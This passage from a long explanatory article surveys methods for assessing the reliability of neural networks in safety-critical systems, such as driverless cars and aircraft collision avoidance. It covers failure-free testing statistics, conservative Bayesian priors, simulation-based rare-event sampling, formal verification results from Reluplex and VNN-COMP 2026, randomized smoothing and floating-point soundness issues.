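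A low overall failure rate can also hide a high rate in some situations. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that one global failure probability rarely suits a network, because its performance depends so much on the situation. They divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and estimate a failure probability for each. This is more informative but needs more data. If rain at night makes up 2% of driving, a fleet has to drive fifty hours to collect one hour of it. Data was also limited for the hip-fracture network from the previous section. Its test set had only 38 subtle fractures, so even if the network had found them all, the result would have shown only that it misses fewer than about 8% of such fractures.

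The second assumption is that failures are independent. Errors in successive camera frames are not independent, so 3,000 consecutive frames do not count as 3,000 demands. Testers can instead count whole encounters or trips, which are closer to independent, but there are far fewer of them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes independence as an approximation at best, even for successive decisions by a car's safety monitor, and recommends checking how much a claim depends on this assumption.

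Testers also have to notice every failure. If they notice only half, a clean record supports an upper limit on the failure rate that is twice as high as they think. When a safety driver takes over, someone has to judge what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad point out that the same problem arises when the car's own monitor intervenes. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary, so analysts have to use recorded data to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Their answer depends on how they model the reactions of other road users.

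They also found that even an assessor who is trying to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions if the logs record that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Simulation makes very long tests easier to run, but as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011, it is then uncertain whether the test equipment, and whatever decides which answers are correct, can be trusted.

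The last assumption is that the system stays the same, and developers of driverless cars break it on purpose whenever they release an improvement.

### What an update does to the evidence

On the strictest view, any change to the system resets the count of test miles to zero. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, report that IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. If RAND's hundred cars got new software every six weeks, they would cover about 2.5 million miles between updates. Even with no failures, those miles would support an upper limit of about 120 failures per 100 million miles, roughly a hundred times the death rate for human drivers. Running the cars for more years would not lower that limit for any one version, because each update would restart the count.

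Such strictness is needed because a bad fix can do unlimited harm. Most models of debugging assume that every fix works, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993) saw a long run without failure as the only way to become confident that a particular fix had added no new fault. They also cited evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving, because the next fix is as likely to make them worse as better.

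Salako and colleagues consider the strict rule too severe. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though it is weaker evidence. Sometimes engineers also have good reason to expect an improvement. For example, if they add an independent monitor that can only stop the machine, the new version should fail dangerously only where the old one did. Regulators already accept arguments of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires changes to leave safety at least as good as before.

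It is hard to judge how much of an old system's record should count towards its replacement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that reusing beliefs about the old system as the starting point for the new one gives optimistic results, even when the new one is certainly better.

After passing the same test, an improved network can be more likely to have a fault than the version it replaced. Suppose the old version had an even chance of being perfect and an even chance of failing on one request in ten. A thousand requests without a failure would practically rule out the fault. Now suppose the new version is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one request in a thousand. It is at least as good in both cases, but its fault is so rare that a flawed copy has a 37% chance of passing the same test. After a pass,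 the probability that the new version is flawed is still about 27%.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much a car's past record should count when the conditions change but the car does not. In their example, a car that has driven in a city in winter will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 10,000. They take the worst case among all the starting beliefs that fit these statements. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is about whether summer is more dangerous. They leave software updates to future work.

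Using test results from one version of a system as evidence about the next relies on small changes usually having small effects. That assumption looks weaker for a retrained network than for a conventional program with one repaired line, because retraining can change every weight, and D'Amour and colleagues found that equally accurate copies of a network can fail on different images. A clean record for one version is therefore poor evidence about the rare failures of the next. The evidence carries over better when an update leaves the network's weights alone and changes, say, the car's route planning, although the car may then meet different scenes.

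### What testing can show

Testing can support much more modest claims. About 3,000 representative demands without a failure support a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand, and about 30,000 support 10⁻⁴. Britain's nuclear industry has built such limits into its designs. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the requirement for the software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B reactor as 10⁻³ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a British guideline under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software is better than 10⁻⁴. The rest of the plant must then provide any further safety required.

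Later writers often quoted 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ as the general limit of what testing can prove. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected that they had never set a general limit. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required, and a few lines of code in a reactor trip are easier to test than air traffic control. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Ashmore (2014) likewise argued that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He worried that standards which don't require measurement lead engineers to miss chances to reduce risk.

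When demands are rare, a modest failure probability per demand can support a very low failure rate per hour. In the earlier example of emergency braking, a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand meant one missed emergency in ten million hours. Three thousand realistic emergencies on a test track could support that claim, while ordinary driving would take 30 million hours. But the same network can also brake hard for a pedestrian who isn't there, which is dangerous with a truck close behind. It can make that mistake at any moment of a trip, so the track tests provide very little evidence about how often it happens. Showing a false-braking rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour would still take 30 million hours of ordinary driving.

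## Can a failure rate be estimated with less testing?

Showing that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000 takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, if the test record is the only evidence. Assessors usually have other evidence, such as how the developers built the system, how it responds to slight variations of the test images, or how it performs in simulation. Researchers have found ways to use such evidence to shorten the test, but each method relies on assumptions that need to be justified.

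### Starting from partial confidence

A Bayesian assessment needs a starting belief about the failure rate. Stating that belief in full means giving a probability to every possible rate, and hardly anyone can justify that much detail.

In conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City St George's, University of London, and elsewhere have developed, the assessor states a single belief instead of a complete prior distribution. For example, the assessor might have 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000. Infinitely many distributions fit that belief, so the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test, and the assessor claims only that much confidence.

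Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove what this worst distribution looks like. Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, the developers' goal, and let p be the higher limit that the assessor wants to claim. If the test produces no failures, the worst distribution has just two points:

- With probability θ, the system only just meets the goal and fails with probability ε. Of all systems that meet the goal, this one is the least likely to pass the test.
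- With probability 1−θ, it fails with a probability just above p. Of all systems that exceed the limit, this one is the most likely to pass by luck.

These systems survive n demands with probabilities (1−ε)ⁿ and (1−p)ⁿ. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence that the failure probability is at most p:

θ(1−ε)ⁿ / [θ(1−ε)ⁿ + (1−θ)(1−p)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁵ and p = 10⁻³, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after 755 demands without a failure, a quarter of the usual 3,000. The assessor needs fewer demands because they start with 90% confidence from prior belief, which is odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% means slightly more than doubling the odds, to 19 to 1. Each successful demand multiplies the odds by about 1.001, so 755 are enough.

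| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 5,200 |
| 0.5 | About 3,000 |
| 0.8 | About 1,600 |
| 0.9 | 755 |
| 0.95 | None |

An assessor who starts with 95% confidence in the stricter goal already has 95% confidence in the looser limit and doesn't need the test at all. It is therefore dangerous to overstate θ. If the evidence only justified a θ of 0.5, the 755 demands would support a confidence of 68%, not 95%. (Unlike the 95% confidence in the previous section, this 95% is how strongly the assessor may believe the claim.)

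The same calculation changes the number of miles a driverless car would need. RAND estimated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. According to Zhao and colleagues, 69 million miles are enough if an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that the car's death rate is a hundred times lower than the human one. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the car needs 476 million miles, more than if the assessor had ignored this prior belief altogether.

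The prior also restricts what the assessor can claim. No amount of failure-free testing supports a limit below ε, because the prior allows for a failure probability of exactly ε. Limits just above ε take more testing with the prior than without it. In the example, claiming a failure probability of at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ would take about 750,000 demands, compared with 270,000 without the prior.

### What one failure does

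If the system fails during testing, the worst case changes, because a nearly perfect system is the least likely of those that meet the goal to have produced a failure. The assessor therefore also has to state a floor, the lowest failure probability that any such system could have. If the floor in the example is one in a billion, a test with one failure has to run for about 14,600 demands to give 95% confidence, compared with about 4,700 without the prior. The prior belief that cut a failure-free test to a quarter of its length makes this test about three times as long, because a failure is much more surprising in a system that was supposed to be excellent.

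Salako and Muhammad found an even harsher effect in a safety monitor that can fail in two ways, by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If the assessor sets a floor only for the total failure probability, it remains possible that a good monitor practically never raises false alarms and that all its rare failures are misses. A single false alarm would then be overwhelming evidence that the monitor is bad. Worst-case confidence would drop to zero, and no later run of successes could restore it. Assessors can avoid this by setting a floor for each type of failure, which they might justify with the error rates of comparable systems.

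The formula also assumes that demands are independent. In another of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the assessor has some doubt about this, and confidence first rises as the clean record grows but later falls towards zero. A very long clean record may only mean that conditions stayed easy, and that explanation becomes more plausible as the record grows.

### Where the prior confidence could come from

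For conventional software, Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor estimate what fraction of systems built and verified in the same way proved as good as expected after long use, then lower that figure somewhat out of caution. Such records are harder to use for neural networks, because even equally accurate copies of one network make different mistakes.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, propose using mathematical proofs that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Their example uses inputs on a line. A tool proves that the network gives the same answer throughout a short stretch around each known input. If these stretches cover 99.9% of the line, and all points are equally likely in use, then the next input has a 0.1% chance of falling outside them, which gives an ε of 0.001. The assessor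 still has to choose θ, the confidence that the tool works correctly and that every input in a stretch deserves the same answer. The paper calls choosing θ an open challenge. An image has thousands of dimensions instead of one, and small proven regions around known images cover practically none of the possible images.

A more practical source is a simple backup without machine learning, such as one that only brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a component by established methods. Zhao, Salako and colleagues had this kind of design in mind when they suggested how someone could be 90% confident in a car before it drove on public roads. But in that case the saving of 206 million miles comes from confidence in the backup and is not evidence of the network's reliability.

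Developers might also use evidence from an earlier version. Suppose the old version of the car has driven its 69 million miles without a death. In Zhao and colleagues' calculation, an assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no more dangerous needs another 19 million miles from it. One who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, far more than the old version had to drive. The calculation credits the new version only for being no worse than the old one, not directly for meeting the engineering goal. It is hard to see what would justify being 99% sure that a retrained network is no more dangerous.

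### Adding up errors cell by cell

Another approach gets more information out of each labelled image. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide all possible inputs into small cells. For each cell they estimate how often inputs from actual use fall into it and how often the network is wrong there. They multiply the two numbers and add up the products:

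failure probability = Σ (chance that an input falls in the cell) × (error rate in the cell)

The group, based mainly at the University of Liverpool, demonstrated the method on a small problem that Siemens Mobility set. Each input is a point in a square and has one of two labels, which might stand for red and green traffic lights.

1. They measured the smallest distance between two points with different labels, 0.004013, and made the cells slightly narrower than that. All points in a cell should then have the same correct label. This gave 250 × 250 cells.
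2. They estimated how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the distribution of the collected points. This step needs no labels.
3. They ran the network on random points in each cell and counted the errors. If a cell contained labelled data, its label served as the correct answer. If it was empty, they used the network's own most common answer. If it contained both labels, they assumed that the network was always wrong there.
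4. They added up the products.

They repeated this on two more artificial sets of points and, with some shortcuts, on two image collections.

| Data | Error rate on the test set | Estimate from the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.5% | 23.4% |

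The gap between the columns is a problem for the method, which assumes that the collected data represent actual use. If they do, the ordinary error rate on the test set is already an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, and an estimate ten times lower needs an explanation. One likely cause is how the method treats empty cells. If the network gives the same wrong answer everywhere in an empty cell, the method takes that answer as correct and counts the cell as error-free. The gap was largest for the sparse data, which probably left the most cells empty.

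For the photographs, the estimate was 23.4%, almost three times the test error. The method treats every small random change to an image as equally likely, and the network often failed on the changed images. A real camera may rarely produce such changes, in which case the estimate is too high.

Weighting the cells by how often they occur changes the average error rate. On the handwritten digits, it was 10.7% when every cell counted equally and 3.7% when common cells counted more, a difference that a plain robustness score would not have shown.

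### Too many cells

The square has two dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Splitting each number into just "high" and "low" would create more than 10⁹²⁴ cells. The Liverpool group therefore trained a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, divided this smaller space into cells and tested only the most common ones, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. At the reported 6.74 seconds per cell, testing the cells one after another would take about 43 hours for the photographs alone.

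*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), a longer study from the group, tests inputs close to randomly chosen images instead of trying to cover the whole input space. The team tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, including a pipe and its docking cage, and on a real wheeled robot that reads traffic signs. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which developers also train the network on images altered to provoke mistakes. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability for the underwater vehicle. For the robot, it reduced a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the team warned that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

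The study lists seven assumptions, among them that the network does better than random guessing in every cell and that the estimates for different cells are independent. It expresses doubt that any equally rigorous method could work with weaker ones. Better statistics also won't remove the limit that all the extra tests lie close to images already collected. They show how the network handles a slightly darker or noisier picture of a known pedestrian, but if nobody has recorded a man in a dinosaur costume, no test will be close to such an image.

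### Sorting by weather and light

The CUBICS method of Herd and colleagues keeps the number of cells from growing too large by dividing the ODD into situations that people can name. The team tested a pedestrian detector on 10,000 street images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset that records the weather and time of day. The detector found 65% of the people overall, 65% in clear daylight, 58% on rainy nights, and 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

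With data on only 22 people, the true detection rate in such fog could be anywhere between about 8% and 45%. The overall figure doesn't show this uncertainty, because it comes from 24,650 people and so looks very precise. When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations, weighting each by how often it occurred, they got the same average but about 21 times as much uncertainty on their measure.

CUBICS doesn't reduce the amount of evidence required, but developers can use it to decide which conditions to collect that evidence in. They would learn much more from a hundred more images taken on foggy mornings than from another thousand taken on sunny afternoons. If they can't get the foggy images, they can exclude fog from the ODD. The Liverpool method can in principle detect differences that no weather record contains, but its cells mean little to an engineer deciding where a car may drive.

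Even twelve conditions with three values each make 531,441 combinations, most of which would contain no data. In the test images, only one truck appeared in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS then estimated a detection rate of 33% for that combination, mostly because it starts from a neutral assumption of 50%. It also treats all misses alike, whether the person is close to the car or barely visible in the distance. It gives old results full weight even after the detector's performance has drifted, and it leaves out conditions that nobody listed.

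### Making rare events common in simulation

In a simulator, developers can make dangerous situations more frequent instead of waiting for them to occur, then correct the estimated failure rate for this. This technique is called importance sampling.

Suppose a car is at risk only when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in heavy rain, which happens on one trip in 100,000, and the car then hits the pedestrian one time in ten. The collision rate is one per million trips. To measure it to within about 10%, developers need around a hundred collisions, so ordinary simulation would take 100 million trips. Now they change the simulator so that the pedestrian steps out on half of all trips. The event is 50,000 times as common as in reality, so each collision counts as only 1/50,000 of a collision. After 2,000 trips they expect about a hundred collisions, which gives

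100 × (1/50,000) / 2,000 = 10⁻⁶

This is the right answer, and it took only a fifty-thousandth of the trips. But the developers had to know which situation was dangerous. If the car also hits cyclists at a certain kind of junction, on one trip in a million, the 2,000 trips will almost certainly include no such collision. The estimate will then be half the true rate, and the developers could not detect the error from the results.

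Multilevel splitting needs less advance knowledge. The simulator runs many trips, keeps the tenth that came closest to a collision, and starts new variations from those. It repeats this until collisions occur. If it takes six rounds, each keeping one tenth, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The longer Liverpool study used this technique to find rare errors among inputs close to a given image, and compares the number of runs needed with ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling needs on the order of 1/probability runs, while splitting needs a fixed number per round, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/probability. With 1,000 runs per round, the example takes about 6,000 runs instead of a million or more. The saving depends on having a measure of closeness that leads towards the failure. Distance to the pedestrian may work for late braking, but it gives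 little guidance if the detector suddenly misses someone because of the pattern on a coat.

Adaptive stress testing uses a search program, often one that learns by trial and error, to control a simulated car's surroundings, such as how pedestrians move and how noisy the sensors are. The program gains points for causing a collision and loses points for every unlikely event it uses, so it looks for the most probable way to make the car fail. It might find, for example, a collision with a child who hesitates at the kerb and then runs. The search produces a list of plausible failures for developers to fix, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because it neither finds every failure nor samples failures in proportion to how often they occur. Developers can also use the list to decide which situations importance sampling should make more common.

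### When the simulator is wrong

All these techniques reduce the error from running too few trips, but they don't correct errors in the simulator. If pedestrians step out from behind vans ten times as often in reality as in the simulator, the estimated collision rate will be ten times too low, however many trips the developers run. Salako and Muhammad note that accelerated methods typically need validated models or very detailed data.

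Simulation is harder to rely on for neural networks because they respond to pixels, and a simulated street can have realistic traffic but still look slightly artificial. Error rates rose even on the new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, so testers shouldn't assume without evidence that error rates on rendered images will match those on real ones. They could be higher or lower.

Developers can check a simulator against real driving for common events such as hard braking. They can't easily do so for fatal collisions, because they would need a reliable real-world rate, which is what they are trying to estimate. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* says that, for a simulation to be trusted, developers must justify its fidelity, cover enough scenarios and check it with at least some real tests.

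In their 2020 study of road testing, Zhao and colleagues reported that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Driving 20 million real miles without a death would support an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about fourteen times the human rate. Ten billion simulated miles without a death would support a limit of 0.03, far below the human rate, but only if a simulated mile were as good evidence as a real one.

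Zhao and colleagues instead suggest using failure-free simulated driving to raise θ, an assessor's confidence before real tests begin that the system meets its goal. Doubts about the simulator limit how high θ can go. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the simulator is misleading, and no other evidence that the system meets its goal. In the worst case, the system misses the goal whenever the simulator is wrong, so θ cannot exceed 0.8 even after billions of simulated miles. With θ at 0.8, the system in the example with a limit of 10⁻³ would still have to handle about 1,600 real demands without a failure.

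## Can a network be proved correct within its limits?

No amount of driving, on roads or in simulation, can test most of the inputs a car's network could receive. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a stated set at once. This works because a network whose weights no longer change is a long but fixed calculation, which a program can analyse like any other formula.

A proof needs a property, which is a region of inputs and a condition the output must meet for every input in that region. An example from aviation is "if another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching, never advise the pilot to carry on". A program called a verifier then looks for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the condition. It finds one, proves none exists, or runs out of time.

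### Bounds and cases

Many networks use neurons that apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a tiny network with one input, x, and two such neurons:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The property to prove is that y is never negative when x is between 0 and 1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the range of each quantity in turn:

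1. x lies in [0, 1], so ReLU(x) does too.
2. x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5].
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 0.5 and at most 1 − 0, which gives [−0.5, 1].

The proof fails because the range includes negative numbers. But y could only reach −0.5 if x were 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second. The method does not account for both neurons receiving the same x.

Splitting the input range at x = 0.5 solves this. When x is in [0, 0.5], the first neuron gives a value in [0, 0.5] and the second gives 0, so y is in [0, 0.5]. When x is in [0.5, 1], the first gives a value in [0.5, 1] and the second a value in [0, 0.5], so y is in [0, 1]. Neither range includes a negative number, which proves the property.

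Tighter bounds can make the split unnecessary. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron's output is x, and the second's is at most 0.5x. So y is at least x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is never negative. The best current verifiers combine linear bounds like this one with splitting.

In larger networks, verifiers often split on neurons instead of inputs. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and it is easy to handle once the verifier assumes one or the other. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Verifiers are useful because most real problems are much easier than the worst case.

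### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Its five advisories are "clear of conflict", which means carry on, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers had calculated the best advisory for many situations and stored the results in a table. The table took up more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware, so they trained neural networks to reproduce it.

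The prototype that Katz and colleagues examined consists of 45 networks and needs less than three megabytes of memory. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), passes them through 300 ReLU neurons and scores each advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still make errors in situations that fall between those tested.

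Katz and colleagues built a verifier, Reluplex, that puts off splitting for as long as possible. It lets neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, corrects them one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only after correcting it repeatedly. Often, splitting about a tenth of the neurons settled all the others. The team checked ten properties:

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result |
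|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| Aircraft straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Aircraft straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
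| Four properties requiring one particular advisory in a given region | 1 each | All proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The violation in the last row was a real error. The network's output differed from the original table, as simulations had already suggested, and the team said that retraining would address it. The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable behaviour that the property wrongly ruled out. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may keep turning even when the other aircraft is far away.

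The ten properties also leave most situations uncovered. The third, for example, applies only when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about three and a half degrees of straight ahead. A network could satisfy all ten and still give bad advice elsewhere. Engineers can add more properties, though, because they understand distance, angle and speed and can work out what an aircraft should do.

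### How far the tools have come

Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove the first ACAS Xu property for 41 of the 45 networks. The best verifier now typically needs about two seconds per network. It was one of thirteen in the field's yearly competition in 2026, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them, proving that the property held in 139 and finding violations in 47. They proved the four cases of the first property that Reluplex had left open, and found that the network breaks the rule against strong turns.

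The main part of the competition had 3,373 problems, on networks with from about 100 parameters (weights and similar numbers) to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

| Problem set | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | 186 of 186 |
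| VGG16, an older photo classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 |
| A much-reduced version of the object detector YOLO | 66 of 72 |
| Small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to make proofs easier | 38 of 60 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 36 of 45 |

Size alone doesn't determine difficulty. Some VGG16 problems let only one pixel change, and the transformers are hard to verify despite being tiny. For the traffic signs, all 36 solved problems were violations, so no tool proved any property. Researchers choose the problems to compare tools, so the 94% doesn't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a new network. The transformer set, for example, leaves out images that a basic method can verify and images for which an ordinary attack finds a counterexample.

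Verifiers have bugs too. A verifier is sound if it never proves something false. An unsound one is dangerous because engineers will stop looking for a failure that it has wrongly ruled out. Eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty, either for a wrong answer or for failing to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one penalty, nnenum had 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made the tool's counterexamples invalid. The published counts don't separate false proofs from such output errors.

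False proofs can also go unnoticed. On the transformer problems, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the overall winner reported 123. The organisers can refute a proof only with a counterexample, and the set's designers had removed the images for which they could find one. ACT's proofs may be correct, but there is no way to confirm this from the competition. Other problem sets include hidden counterexamples to catch tools that report false proofs.

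A better remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built such a checker for the verifier Marabou. Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

The inputs to a pedestrian detector are brightness values. Engineers use a neural network largely because they can't write down which combinations of those values show a pedestrian. Without that definition, a verifier has no condition to check across all the images within a car's ODD.

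Researchers usually prove robustness rather than correctness. They take an image whose correct label they know, allow each pixel value to change by up to a small amount ε, and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces the interest in this property to the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that changes too small for people to see can alter the answers of even the most accurate networks.

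The regions in these proofs are very small. One of the competition's problem sets uses classifiers trained so that proofs succeed more often. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that it stays correct under every allowed change. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, one classifier has an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. A version trained and tested with changes of up to 8 levels has an accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

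That training makes a network much less accurate. The first of these classifiers is wrong on 16.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, while the best network in the study by Recht and colleagues, which had ordinary training, was wrong on 1.6%. A manufacturer who chose the provable network would get guarantees against tiny changes in pixels, but also about ten times as many ordinary errors.

Another problem set covers the movement of a camera in a room, which is closer to real use. The winner proved 93 of the set's 100 properties, but these properties only allow movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 50 km/h moves about 140,000 times as far between frames taken a tenth of a second apart.

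Proofs of robustness also start from labelled images. A new image from the road has no label, so a verifier could show that the network's answer is stable, but not that it is right. If a detector misses a man in a dinosaur costume, it may also miss him in every slightly lighter or darker version of the picture, and the verifier would correctly report that the answer is robust. Robustness can still be used as evidence in reliability models like those in the previous section, but those models need further assumptions to connect it with actual use.

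Some researchers get closer to a real specification by using a second network to generate the images. In one problem set, the generator draws a scene from the distance to a car ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The network being checked then estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats the two networks as one with five inputs, and checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator for all inputs in a small range. The winning verifier proved 8 of the 21 properties and found violations of 12 others.

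This is a meaningful requirement, and the distance gives a correct answer to check the network's output against. But the proof only covers scenes that the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce a car with a mattress on its roof, the proof doesn't apply to one. Showing that a generator covers everything on the road is as hard as the original problem.

### Guarantees from random noise

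Exact proofs become slow for large networks. Randomized smoothing needs less computation and works for a classifier of any size, because it runs the network without analysing it. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer.

A small change to the original image barely shifts this cloud of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits Cohen and colleagues with showing in 2019 that the majority answer is the same for every image within a certain distance. *Position* (2025) gives this distance as

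r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the result is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, each value can change by about 5 of 255 brightness levels. In a photograph of the size VGG16 uses, which has 150,528 values, each value can change by less than one level.

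The guarantee is probabilistic because the computer has to estimate p₁ and p₂ from samples. The arithmetic is the same as for failure-free tests: if 3,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, one can be 95% confident that that answer's probability is at least about 0.999. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, so the deployed system has to take the vote too. A car that processed ten frames a second, with 3,000 noisy copies of each, would run its network 30,000 times a second.

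*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a large improvement on CIFAR-10. The paper measures radius as the sum of the changes to all pixel values, so a radius of 3 is just enough to turn one pixel from black to white.

| Method | Certified accuracy, radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method in the comparison | 69.8% | 59.4% | 29.2% |
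| New method | 86.1% | 85.0% | 81.0% |

The new method gets much of its speed by replacing the network near each image with a linear approximation. Its figures therefore depend on how good that approximation is, so they are a weaker guarantee than an exact proof. Even if the figures are fully correct, they cover only small changes to known photographs, so smoothing doesn't supply the missing definition of a pedestrian.

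### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Even when a network has a clear specification, most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the chip that runs the network rounds its numbers. For example, if a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 1. If it subtracts 100,000,000 from 100,000,000 first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

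*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes efficient ways to use floating-point errors to find inputs that break the guarantees of two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations and behave differently in response, and found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

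An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a trap unless someone put it there, but rounding can still change its answer on an input very close to the boundary between two answers. The competition's organisers have the same difficulty, and they don't penalise a counterexample if it misses the required output by no more than 0.0001.

Verifiers can instead analyse the program as it will run, including the rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 programs for testing such verifiers, from single neuron functions to whole networks, all with known answers. Szász and colleagues argue that these guarantees take far more computation than proofs that assume exact arithmetic. Manufacturers can reduce the work by fixing the chip and the order of operations, so that the proof has to cover only one environment.

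### From one answer to a whole encounter

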